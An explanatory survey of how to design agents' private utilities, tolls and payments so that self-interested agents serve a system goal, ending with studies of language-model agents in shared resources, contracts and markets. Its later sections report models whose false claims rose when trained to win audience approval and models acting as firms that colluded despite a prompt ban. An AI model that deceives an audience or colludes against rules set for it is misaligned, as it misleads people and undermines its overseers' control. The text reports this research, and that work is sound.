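Wolpert and Tumer construct a case with a single router, which rules out side effects on other agents. At each step the router sends one packet along link A or link B. The cost depends on which links the last W packets took, where W is a large number such as 1,000. If a fraction x of them went along A, the next packet costs x² on A and 1 − x on B.

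Suppose the router's private utility is the negative of the cost of the packet it is sending now. The router then always takes the link with the lower cost, which in this case amounts to load balancing, or minimising the total cost of all current traffic. It uses A while x² is below 1 − x and B otherwise, so x settles at about 0.618, where the two costs are equal. Each new packet can change the count by at most one, so x stays there, and every packet has a cost of about 0.382.

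But the average cost over time is x³ + (1 − x)², because a fraction x of the packets each incur a cost of x² and the rest each incur 1 − x. This average is lowest, at 0.369, when x is about 0.549. The router would do better to send fewer packets along A, even though A would then have the lower cost at every step, 0.301 against 0.451.

The router goes wrong because each packet stays in the count for the next W steps. At the balanced point, one more packet on A raises the cost there by 2x/W for each of the roughly xW packets that follow it, a total of 0.764, while one more packet on B adds only 0.382.

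| At x = 0.618 | Cost of the packet itself | Cost it adds to later packets | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link A | 0.382 | 0.764 | 1.146 |
| Link B | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.764 |

A router that compared the full costs, 3x² and 2(1 − x), would settle at x = 0.549. For W = 1,000, Wolpert and Tumer prove that load balancing has a cost of at least 0.380 per packet, while the best rule of the same kind has a cost of at most 0.371. The loss is small in this example, but it occurs even with perfect information and only one agent.

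### Effect sets

To include delayed effects, Wolpert and Tumer make G a function of the system's whole history, meaning every agent's state at every moment. An agent's state includes its action and anything else about it that affects what follows, such as what it has learned. A system is factored at a given moment when, for each agent, a change in that agent's state at that moment raises its private utility if and only if the change raises G, counting all later effects. The other agents' states stay fixed at that moment but may differ later.

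To build such a utility, the designer clamps the agent's whole *effect set*, which is every state, of any agent at any time, that would change if the agent's state at the given moment changed:

g = G(history) − G(history with the effect set clamped).

Wolpert and Tumer set every clamped state to zero. They prove that the result is factored:

1. Suppose the agent changes its state at the given moment. Every state that changes as a result is in the effect set, so in the clamped history it keeps its fixed value.
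2. Every state outside the effect set stays the same, by definition.
3. The subtracted term therefore doesn't change, and g changes by exactly as much as G.

No step of the argument depends on how one state leads to the next, so the result holds for any system dynamics. However, the set of states must be the same for every option the agent has. Wolpert and Tumer define the set by derivatives, which describe small changes around the actual history. If the agent chooses among separate actions, the designer should include every state that any of those actions could alter. Otherwise the set could vary with the agent's choice, and so could the subtracted term.

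For example, suppose an operator can run a machine fast or gently today, and a colleague will use it tomorrow. Running it fast yields 5 today but wears the machine out, so it yields only 3 tomorrow. Running it gently yields 4 today and 6 tomorrow. The rest of the plant produces 10 in either case, so G is 18 if he runs it fast and 20 if he runs it gently.

| Operator's private utility | Subtracted term after fast | Subtracted term after gentle | g for fast | g for gentle |
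|---|---|---|---|---|
| G with only today's action clamped | 13 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| G with the whole effect set clamped | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| G minus a rerun without the operator | 17 | 17 | 1 | 3 |

Clamping only today's action leaves tomorrow's yield of 3 or 6 in the subtracted term, where it cancels the same yield in G. The operator's utility then counts only today's yield, so the operator runs the machine fast. Clamping the effect set also changes tomorrow's yield to zero, so the subtracted term is 10 in both cases and the operator prefers to run the machine gently.

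The clamped history doesn't have to be possible, because the subtracted term only has to be the same for both of the operator's choices. Here it is impossible, since a machine that nobody used today would still produce tomorrow. To calculate the subtracted term, the designer needs the record of what happened, the list of affected states and the formula for G. The rerun in the last row also gives a factored utility, but the designer has to predict what the machine would yield tomorrow if it stood idle today (7 in this example).

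### Clamping too many states or too few

Designers rarely know an agent's exact effect set. If they also clamp states that the agent can't affect, the utility stays factored, because the agent can't influence the states left unclamped. But variation in the extra clamped states no longer cancels in the subtraction, which makes the utility less learnable. If they clamp every state, the subtracted term is a constant, and the agent has the same incentives as in a team game.

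Leaving out states that the agent affects can make the utility unfactored, as when the designer clamps only today's action. How much harm this does depends on how much of the agent's effect on G passes through the missing states. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave out states they know the agent affects, if they expect the effects to be so weak that including them would mostly add noise.

Some unnecessary entries in an effect set become correct once the agents learn. If a designer gives two agents the same utility because each seems to affect the other, each agent's reward depends on what the other does. Each then adjusts its behaviour to the other's, so each now belongs in the other's effect set.

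### The routing experiments

Wolpert and Tumer tried an estimated version of this utility on simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers. Packets entered in waves. Each wave reached its destinations before the next one started, but it still raised the routers' costs for later waves. A separate agent chose the next link for each combination of router and destination.

An agent's utility compared the total cost of the current wave with the cost if there had been no traffic to the agent's destination. This clamped some states unnecessarily, since it included packets far from the agent's router. It also left some out, because it ignored how other agents would react and how the current wave's load would raise the cost of later waves. Wolpert and Tumer left later waves out of the utility so that agents could get feedback right after each wave.

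The experiments therefore test whether agents do better when their utility includes the harm they cause to other current traffic, but they don't test the correction for delayed effects. With full knowledge, an agent that pursues this utility balances the current load, which can be suboptimal over time, as the single-router case shows.

The experiments compared the learning agents with an idealised form of shortest-path routing, which uses the recent average load at every router to send packets along the path with the lowest routing cost for those packets. The learning agents had less information. Each found the past situation in which the loads on its outgoing links were most similar to the current ones, then chose the link with the best estimated utility. The results are averages over 20 runs.

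One of the networks, Hex, has the layout that produces Braess's paradox. With the first set of cost functions, the average cost per packet was:

| Load | Shortest path, without the new link | Shortest path, with it | Learners, without the new link | Learners, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
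| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

In light traffic, the new link helps both shortest-path routing and the learners. At a load of 4, the link raises the cost of shortest-path routing by 21% but the learners' cost by less than 2%. Without the link, the learners do slightly worse than shortest-path routing because they have to estimate information that shortest-path routing is given.

The pattern was similar in other networks. In Ray, a larger network where more routers have a choice of links, new links raised the shortest-path cost from 165.4 to 197.7 with four packets from each source, while the learners' cost fell from 166.0 to 165.6. With six packets from each source, the new links raised the learners' cost too, but only by about 2%. Wolpert and Tumer report that shortest-path costs were up to 32% higher than the learners', but one pair of figures in their tables, 8.35 against 5.93,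 implies a gap of 41%.

However, Wolpert and Tumer let an algorithm with full knowledge of the network make some of the decisions, because the learners' program was very simple and never explored. They set this "steering" to 0.5 for the results above, on a scale where 1 gives the algorithm every decision. Without steering, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on Hex and worse on Ray. Two other networks needed very little steering.

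Wolpert and Tumer used steering to imitate a better learning program, which is reasonable for a test of the utility. But they didn't test the same steered learners with any other utility, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the utility and how much from the steering.

### Markov potential games

Later research approached delayed effects through potential games. In a *Markov game*, the system is in some state at each step. The agents' rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the agents' joint action. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy's value to the agent is the expected sum of the agent's rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

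*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Markov potential game* as one with a function Φ of all the agents' policies that changes by the same amount as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy, whatever the starting state. This is an exact potential game with policies in place of actions. If Φ is the expected discounted total of G, the system is factored over policies.

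A game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if every state, taken alone, is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a game that has two agents and two states. In the first state agent 1 always gets 2 and agent 2 gets 0, and in the second state these rewards are swapped. The agents' actions don't affect these rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But each agent picks 0 or 1, and the system changes state if their picks differ. In the first state, agent 1 therefore wants the picks to match and agent 2 wants them to differ. Whatever fixed picks they make, one of them can gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this game is not one.

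There are obstacles besides conflict over states. In another example, both agents want to coordinate, and the system stays in the first state only if both choose action 0. In a single round, each agent's reward is a shared potential plus a term that only the other agent controls. Over time, though, an agent's own choices affect how long the system stays in the first state, and so how often the agent receives the term the other controls.

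The same thing can happen to a designer who gives agents a separate difference utility for each round. Suppose a repair robot's daily score is the plant's output minus what the output would be that day without the robot. A well-maintained plant produces 10 with the robot and 9 without it, and a worn one produces 8 with it and 2 without it. The robot can service the plant each evening without reducing output. It scores 1 a day if it does and 6 if it doesn't, so it lets the plant wear out, and daily output falls from 10 to 8. Each day's score is factored for that day's output, because the robot can't change the plant's condition during the day, but the robot chose that condition the evening before. Clamping the whole effect set prevents this, because the subtracted term then no longer depends on the next day's condition.

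### Conditions that are sufficient

Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes a game with a potential in every state a Markov potential game. The first is that the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next. This is easy to check, but it excludes all delayed effects that pass through the state. The second allows such effects, provided that no agent's policy can change the expected total of the terms in its own reward that the other agents control. A team game meets this condition because it has no such terms. The repair robot's score doesn't meet it, because it contains a subtracted term whose total depends on the robot's own policy.

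A Markov potential game doesn't need a potential in every state either. Leonardos and colleagues describe one with a state in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the next state, each agent receives what the other got before, adjusted for discounting, so both gain equally over the two steps.

A more useful condition for delayed effects is that each agent has a local state that only its own actions influence. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) notes that if a potential also changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent's local state and action change together, the whole game is a Markov potential game. The rest of the agent's reward then depends only on the other agents' states and actions, which it can't influence even later.

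Brock, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating Distributed Energy Resources with Nodal Pricing in Distribution Networks*, developed related conditions for households with batteries, electric cars and heat pumps. Charging its battery now gives a household more power to use later but doesn't change the charge in its neighbours' batteries. Each household's controller has data only on that household's devices and demand and on the wholesale price, so it can't react to the charge in a neighbour's battery. The households still affect one another through local prices, which the network operator sets at the marginal cost of supplying each location. In a simulated test network, the resulting equilibrium was close to the social optimum.

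Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents in a Markov potential game converge to an equilibrium even when they all learn at the same time, provided each adjusts its policy in small steps in the direction that raises its own value fastest. A change in one agent's policy changes that agent's value and Φ by the same amount, so the agents' separate steps add up to a single step uphill on Φ. To come within ε of an equilibrium, the agents need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² if they know these directions exactly, and to 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from samples. They may still reach an equilibrium at which Φ is below its maximum.

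Leonardos and colleagues also ran a simulation in which eight agents chose among four places and each preferred places with more agents. If more than four chose the same place, the system moved to a state with much lower rewards, and it returned only once no place held more than two. In all ten runs the agents learned to split equally between the two most attractive places, which avoided the bad state. The steps in these runs were several thousand times larger than the proof allows, but with steps ten times larger still, the agents didn't converge consistently.

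### When the potential is only approximate

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Markov α-Potential Games* that few real systems provably meet the exact definition. They therefore allow an error α, the largest possible difference between an agent's gain from changing its policy and the change in the potential. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such a potential for some α. If an agent gains more than α, the potential must rise, but it may fall if the gain is smaller, so the result is useful only if α is small.

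For congestion games with changing states, Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on α that falls as the number of agents grows, provided that the next state depends smoothly enough on the total use of each resource. This makes sense because one driver among thousands hardly changes tomorrow's traffic. As with the equal split, the designer still has to check that the potential agrees with G.

Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Markov Population Potential Game*, study traffic with so many drivers that each has a negligible effect. They prove that the discounted sum of the potentials for each step is a potential for the whole game under two conditions. The first is symmetry, meaning that extra traffic on either of two options must have the same effect on the reward from the other. The second is that extra traffic on any option must not change the chances of reaching each next state, on average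 over all traffic.

According to Liu and colleagues, the symmetry condition often holds in transport, but the second condition generally doesn't. For instance, a taxi driver's chance of finding a passenger depends on how many other taxis are searching nearby. If only symmetry holds, maximising the summed potential gives an approximate equilibrium, in which the options drivers use in the same state differ in value by at most ε. Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on ε that is zero when traffic doesn't affect the transitions between states. Their definition of approximate equilibrium doesn't cover unused options, so one of them could be better by more than ε.

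Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, studies how fast agents can learn when each observes the system's state but only its own costs. He bounds the gap to equilibrium, averaged over time. If agents keep their policies fixed while they collect samples, one part of this bound shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), where T measures how long they learn, so halving that part takes about 16 times as long. If they update after every step, it shrinks roughly as T^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 180 times as long.

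Other parts of the limit don't shrink with time. They depend on α, on any lasting bias in the agents' estimates, and on how far one agent's action can shift the probabilities of the next state. If agents strongly affect one another's future, Etesami's guarantee can therefore stay weak however long they learn.

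## Agents with interests or information of their own

Drivers, firms and software that works for a customer have private utilities that the system designer did not set. The designer can only add payments and rules.

Let u be what an agent gets before any payment, measured in money, and let G be the sum of u over all agents. Payments only move money between parties, so G doesn't include them.

### Tolls

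With the right toll, such an agent ends up with a difference utility. The toll has to equal what the agent's action costs the others, compared with its absence:

toll = (others' total without the agent) − (others' total with the agent).

The agent's own u and the others' total with the agent add up to G, so after paying the toll it has

u − toll = G(x, r) − G(r without the agent).

This is the removal utility, although the designer has not changed u. For example, suppose the other two agents are on task A. Under the equal split, the third agent gets 3 on A but lowers each of the others' shares from 4 to 3, so its toll is 2. On B it gets 2 and its toll is 0. After the toll, it has 1 on A and 2 on B, so it chooses B.

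Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes one on each task a firm automates, because automation imposes a cost on others through the labour market.

Tolls also keep the six drivers off the short cut. One more car adds 10 to the delay of every other car on a narrow stretch and 1 on a wide one. With three drivers on each highway, each driver slows two others on each stretch, so his toll is 20 + 2 = 22. The first driver to try the short cut would slow five others on the narrow stretches and pay 50. His delay plus the toll comes to 105 on the highway and 131 on the short cut, the same totals as under the removal utility, so he stays on the highway.

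If the authority keeps the money, though, every driver pays 105, which is more than the 92 in the bad equilibrium without tolls. G is higher, but the authority gets the gain. *The AI Layoff Trap* similarly finds that, under its tax, firms earn the profit of their joint optimum only if they get the revenue back as a lump sum. A lump sum doesn't depend on what the firm does, so it doesn't change the incentive.

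A toll of 3 on the short cut alone would also work for six drivers. The first to use it would save only 2, so nobody would use it or pay the toll. But with four drivers, two on each highway, the first to switch would save 11 and leave the others worse off by 19 in total, and a toll of 3 wouldn't stop him. The authority has to know the traffic to set a flat toll correctly.

### Groves and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

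Sometimes only the agents themselves know what an outcome is worth to them. The designer then has to ask, and the payments have to make honesty worthwhile. A Groves mechanism, named after the economist Theodore Groves, works as follows:

1. Each agent reports what each possible outcome is worth to it.
2. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent receives the total value that the others reported for that outcome, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports.

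An agent's payoff is therefore its true value for the outcome, plus the others' reported values, plus a term it can't influence. The agent wants the outcome that maximises the sum of its true value and the others' reports, while the designer picks the outcome that maximises the sum of the agent's *reported* value and the others' reports. If the agent tells the truth, these sums are the same, so the designer picks the outcome the agent wants, and the agent can't do better by lying, whatever the others report.

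These payments again give the agent G plus a term it cannot control. The agent's action is now its report, and G uses the other agents' reported values, so it equals the true G only if those reports are honest.

For the remaining amount, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) version subtracts the highest total that the others could have had without the agent. The agent then pays exactly the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total.

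Suppose three residents are considering a bridge that costs 12, which they would split equally. It is worth 10 to Ana, 3 to Ben and 1 to Carl. After paying 4 each, they would gain 6, −1 and −3. Their total gain is 2, so the town should build the bridge.

| Resident | Gain from the bridge | Others' total with the bridge | Others' best total without this resident | VCG payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
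| Ana | +6 | −4 | 0 (no bridge) | 4 | +2 |
| Ben | −1 | +3 | +3 (bridge) | 0 | −1 |
| Carl | −3 | +5 | +5 (bridge) | 0 | −3 |

Carl would prefer no bridge. Without VCG payments, he could claim that it would cost him 6, which would bring the total to −1, stop the project and save him 3. With the payments, he would have to pay 5 for this lie, because it would deprive Ana and Ben of a combined gain of 5, and he would end up 2 worse off than if he had been honest. If Ana understated her gain as 3 to reduce her payment, the town would not build and she would get 0 instead of 2. Overstating it would change nothing, because her payment depends only on Ben's and Carl's reports.

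Under the same rule, the highest bidder for a single item pays the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 10 and 7, the winner pays 7, which is what the item would have been worth to the runner-up.

Like the factored condition, the guarantee applies to one agent at a time. If Ana and Ben both claimed a gain of 20, neither claim alone would change the decision, so neither agent would pay. Ana would be left with 6 instead of 2, enough to reward Ben for his help.

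The 4 that Ana pays when everyone is honest is also a problem. If Ben and Carl split it, Carl could report a loss of 4.9 instead of 3. The town would still build the bridge, but Ana would have to pay 5.9, and Carl would receive half of the increase. To keep him honest, the money has to leave the group. The three residents together then end up 2 worse off than with no bridge, and Ben and Carl would rather not take part.

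### When payments can't add up to G

*Budget balance* requires the agents' payoffs to add up to exactly what the system produces. This is easy when the agents are programs that only maximize their scores. A designer can give each of n agents a score of G/n, which rises and falls with G, and the n scores add up to G.

An agent with costs of its own needs more than a fraction of the gain it produces, like the colleague who wouldn't work an extra hour for a third of the proceeds. Say the third agent finds task B unpleasant, but moving there would add 1 to the yield. For the agent to move whenever that gain exceeds its cost, it must receive the whole 1. It will if its payoff is the yield plus a term that depends only on the other agents' actions.

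Payoffs of this form add up to G only if

nG + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ = G,

where each D leaves out one agent's action. There is a simple test for whether such terms exist. Pick two actions for each agent and calculate G for every combination. Add the values where an even number of agents have switched to their second action, and subtract those where an odd number have. The result is called the n-way mixed difference of G.

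If the budget balances, the mixed difference has to be zero. Each combination has a partner in which only agent 1 acts differently. D₁ is the same in both, but one counts as plus and the other as minus, so D₁ cancels out. The other terms cancel in the same way. For the three agents, starting with all on A and switching to B, the result is

9 − 3 × 10 + 3 × 9 − 3 = 9 − 30 + 27 − 3 = 3.

So no payments can give all three agents the full effect of their actions on the yield and also add up to the yield.

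Conversely, if the mixed difference is zero for every choice of actions, G is a sum of terms that each leave out at least one agent's action, and the designer can build the Ds from these terms.

The six drivers pass the test. Delays on their roads rise linearly with traffic, so each pair of cars on the same stretch adds a fixed amount to the total. No such effect involves more than two drivers, so the money can always go to a driver outside the pair, who has no influence over it. The authority can give each driver a quarter of the tolls that the other five would pay if he stayed at home. With three drivers on each highway, those tolls would come to 88, so each driver gets back 22, which is what he paid. If he took the short cut, his refund would still be 22. The refunds always add up to the revenue, because the other four drivers split each pair's tolls equally.

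The bridge fails the test when reports replace actions and the highest possible total gain replaces G. Suppose Ana's gain could be 6 or 3, Ben's −1 or 0, and Carl's −3 or 0. The highest total is 2 at the original (first) values. If one gain changes, it is 0 for Ana's, 3 for Ben's and 5 for Carl's. If two change, it is 0 for Ana's and Ben's, 2 for Ana's and Carl's, and 6 for Ben's and Carl's. If all three change, it is 3. The mixed difference is 2 − (0 + 3 + 5) + (0 + 2 + 6) − 3 = −1, so no Groves payments balance in all eight cases.

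### Holmstrom's theorem on teams

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which people can see the total output but not how hard anyone worked. Each member chooses how hard to work, dislikes working harder, and receives pay that depends only on total output. He proved that if the members' pay always adds up to the output, the efficient effort levels can't be an equilibrium.

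Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, fills in the gaps in the proof. The argument starts from the efforts that maximise output minus the cost of effort:

1. At these efforts, a little more output is worth exactly what it costs any member to produce. Otherwise that member should work more or less.
2. A member who slacks enough to lower output by a small amount ε therefore saves effort worth about ε.
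3. To prevent this, the member's pay has to fall by at least about ε.
4. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the pay of all n members has to fall by this much, a total of about nε.
5. But output has fallen by only ε, so pay that adds up to output can fall by only ε in total. With more than one member, this is a contradiction.

A shorter proof compares slopes, but it covers only pay that changes smoothly with output. Border's version also rules out sudden bonuses and fines, as long as the budget still balances.

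Suppose three colleagues each produce 12 an hour, and working *a* hours costs each of them *a*². The best plan is for each to work six hours, because the marginal cost of effort, 2*a*, then equals 12. Total output is 216 and total effort costs 108, which leaves a surplus of 108. If they share output equally, each receives only 4 for an extra hour's work, so each stops after two hours and the surplus falls to 60.

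Border shows that the team can reach the best efforts if it is willing to throw money away. Each colleague could get a bonus of 70 if output reaches 216, and nothing otherwise. If the other two work six hours each, the third gets the bonus by also working six hours, at a cost of only 36, and loses it by working less. The bonuses add up to 210, which leaves 6 of the output over. However, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to do nothing, because one colleague working alone would need 18 hours, at a cost of 324, to reach the target.

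According to Holmstrom, one reason to have an owner separate from the workers is to run schemes that don't balance. But an owner who keeps whatever the colleagues don't receive gets 6 when they reach the target and 215 when they just miss it, so the owner could profit by paying one colleague to slack.

A fixed fee avoids this cliff. The owner promises to pay each colleague the entire output minus a fixed fee of 144. Each colleague then receives 12 for an extra hour, and so works six hours whatever the others do.

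| Pay for each colleague | Is six hours each an equilibrium? | Does pay add up to output? | Result for each colleague at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of output | No | Always | 20 |
| All of the output | Yes | No, it comes to 648 for an output of 216 | 180 |
| All of the output, minus 144 | Yes | Only at an output of 216 | 36 |
| 70 if output reaches 216 | Yes, but so is no work at all | Only at an output of 0; at 216, 6 is left over | 34, or 0 if nobody works |

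The fee balances the budget when everyone behaves as planned. If output falls to zero, each colleague owes 144, so the scheme needs members who can pay and who trust one another enough to sign. The designer also has to know the best output in advance to set the fee.

A designer therefore has to decide what to give up. Equal shares balance the budget but lose efficiency. Tolls and VCG payments keep efficiency but can leave money that the designer must not return to the agents. Some payments also leave an agent worse off than if it had stayed away, as happened to Ben and Carl, so the designer must be able to make everyone take part.

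The theorem depends on its assumptions about people and measurement. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that when members dislike risk, unbalanced contracts no longer generally lead to the best efforts. Balanced contracts can then sometimes succeed, and the one that works most widely is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low.

Measuring several separate dimensions of output also helps, as *Joint Production in Teams* shows. If each of n members makes one choice, balanced pay that never drives a member below a minimum can almost always support the best efforts if the number of dimensions is greater than n/(n − 1), and not otherwise. For the three colleagues this threshold is 1.5, so two separate measures of their output would be enough. A shortfall in only one measure gives some information about who slacked.

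### How much agents have to care about G

Instead of replacing an agent's interests, a designer can ask how large a share of G has to be added to them. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, define the selfishness level as the smallest α for which some joint action that maximises G becomes a Nash equilibrium when every agent receives u + αG. (If the minimum itself isn't quite enough, any larger α is.)

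To find the selfishness level, Apt and Schäfer take each change away from the best state that would benefit the agent making it, and divide that agent's gain by the loss to G. In the three-agent example, the agent on B gains 1 by moving to A, and G falls by 1, so the selfishness level is 1. At α = 1 the agent gets 2 + 10 = 12 on B and 3 + 9 = 12 on A, so it no longer has a reason to move.

For the six drivers the level is much lower. The first driver to take the short cut saves 2 and raises the total delay by 26, so each driver need only give the total delay 1/13 of the weight they give their own. For the common pot that doubles three people's contributions, the level is 1/3. In general, if n people contribute and the pot multiplies their money by c, the level is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). The temptation to keep the money grows with n and shrinks as c increases.

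In some games the level is infinite, including Cournot competition and Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons. This can happen when agents choose from a continuous range. Near the maximum of the firms' total profit, a tiny increase in one firm's production changes the total by much less than it raises that firm's own profit. So for any fixed α, the firm gains from a small enough increase. But a finite α can bring the firms close to the maximum.

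Paying αG as a subsidy is expensive, since at α = 1 the designer would pay the three agents a total of 30 on top of the 10 they produce. The agents can get the same effect by transferring rewards among themselves, because their choices depend only on how they weigh their own earnings against the others'. To match α = 1, each agent keeps half of its earnings and gives a quarter to each of the other two. If each keeps slightly less than half, the agent on B strictly prefers to stay. If each keeps only a third, everyone receives G/3.

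Agents can also give away too much. If each keeps less than about 23% of its earnings, and each task already has one other agent on it, an agent prefers B, where the others earn more, although G would be higher if it chose A. And if earning takes hard work, even the right transfers lead agents to work less, as the three colleagues did, because they keep only part of what they produce.

### Contracts between language models

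A contract lets agents choose such payments themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2.

Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The payments balance because the mixed difference of the total payoff is 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0.

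Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points in this game and three others. Under the contract rules, every model proposed a contract, the models voted to choose one, and it took effect if all players accepted it. The other arrangements were repeated play with the same partner, play with changing partners whose records were visible, and a mediator to whom players could hand over their decision. Results are scaled from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

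| Arrangement | Average result | After the population shifts to the more successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, longer record | 0.23 | – |
| Changing partners, shorter record | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Pressure to succeed removed the few models that cooperated when there was no arrangement, and models that handled contracts badly when contracts were available. Each combination of models, game and arrangement ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing.

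In theory, all of these arrangements except the shorter record can support cooperation equally well, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue, so the large differences come from how the models used them. Everyone refusing the contract and defecting also remains an equilibrium. The details of a contract matter too. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral promises of payment don't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also cite work by Haupt and colleagues on learning agents, in which some forms of contract rule out every equilibrium with less than the maximum total payoff but can divide that total very unequally.

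### Language models that share a resource

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five language-model agents a shared fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed 7 fish a round. The fish left after each harvest doubled, up to the lake's capacity. In some runs the agents could write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, fine or expel agents, or move money between them, but it couldn't create money.

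Rehm ran eight models five times each and counted a run as a success if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expelled members didn't count as starved.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch, against a need of 35 | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Scarce | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the abundant fishery is uncertain, because its p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 when corrected for the six comparisons Rehm made.

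In the scarce fishery, the group had to shrink or find food elsewhere. Agents often proposed to expel another agent, but across all three fisheries they passed only 1.6% of the bills whose preview named the agent to be expelled. When Rehm replayed one such law with the same models, they cast 8% of their votes in favour when the preview named the agent and 55% when the expulsion would come later. Self-interest explains part of this. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the bill turned out to expel another agent, and 3% of the time when it expelled Qwen itself.

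A treasury of 100 units raised success in the scarce fishery from 2.5% to 27.5%. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Like Holmstrom's owner, the treasury let the agents share out more than they produced. The shortfall was at most 7 units a round, so with careful fishing 100 units could have covered all 12 rounds. Most groups failed anyway, because they still had to restrain their catches and pass a law to distribute the money. Giving the agents more time to reason also raised success to 27.5%, but all of the groups that succeeded this way survived by losing members.

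*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can destroy a resource even when their own interests favour saving it. Four copies of one model, from the GPT, Gemini or Grok family, drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest when moderately full. Each was told to keep its own supply going. They could store energy and cut their use, but they couldn't talk, trade or make rules.

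All three families preserved the reserve as long as demand didn't exceed the reserve's fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20% above that rate, their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the rate. The reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, which reduced the agents' later supply.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated that ideal users who gave each later round 95% of the weight of the one before would have sustained the reserve, even if each cared only about its own supply. The models behaved as if they gave later rounds much less weight. A difference utility that counted harm to the other three wouldn't necessarily correct this, because the models already neglected harm to themselves. A charge at the moment of withdrawal might work better, because it turns a later loss into an immediate one.

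### Language models that compete for an audience

Competition has side effects on people who aren't agents in the system. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of texts, and the training reinforced the texts that most of them preferred. El and Zou then compared each trained model with the original and had a separate model check the texts for false claims.

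The table shows the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. The win rate is the number of percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
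| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth, and most of the changes were small in absolute terms. The abstract's best-known pair of figures, 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deception, combines the Llama model's sales gain from one training method with its rise in deception from another. The sales gain seems real, because human readers preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

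The experiment's remedy, an instruction to stay truthful, didn't prevent the increases. The audience's choice still rewarded persuasive false claims. A fine would change the reward, but El and Zou point out that sellers usually bear the cost only if a court finds them liable. If each false claim does 10 of harm and the authorities catch one in 20, the fine has to be 200 to have the same effect as a toll of 10 on every false claim.

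*Institutional AI* (2026) compares instructions with enforcement in Cournot markets where language models act as firms and can quietly divide the products among themselves. A ban in the prompt reduced this collusion less than rules that a separate system enforced while the market ran.

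## Testing the design and the outcomes it settles on

When a private utility relies on an estimate or leaves out effects the designer couldn't trace, nobody can prove that the system is factored. The designer can still test it by changing one agent's action at a time and comparing the resulting changes in g and G.

### The degree of factoredness

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, turned this comparison into a score. Take a state z of the system and all the states z′ that differ from z only in the state of one agent. The *degree of factoredness* of that agent's private utility at z is

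F = (number of z′ for which [g(z) − g(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] is positive) ÷ (number of z′).

The product is positive when g and G both rise or both fall. A change that affects neither g nor G counts as a failure if the formula is read literally. But Agogino and Tumer give every team game a score of 1, so a tester should count such a change as agreement.

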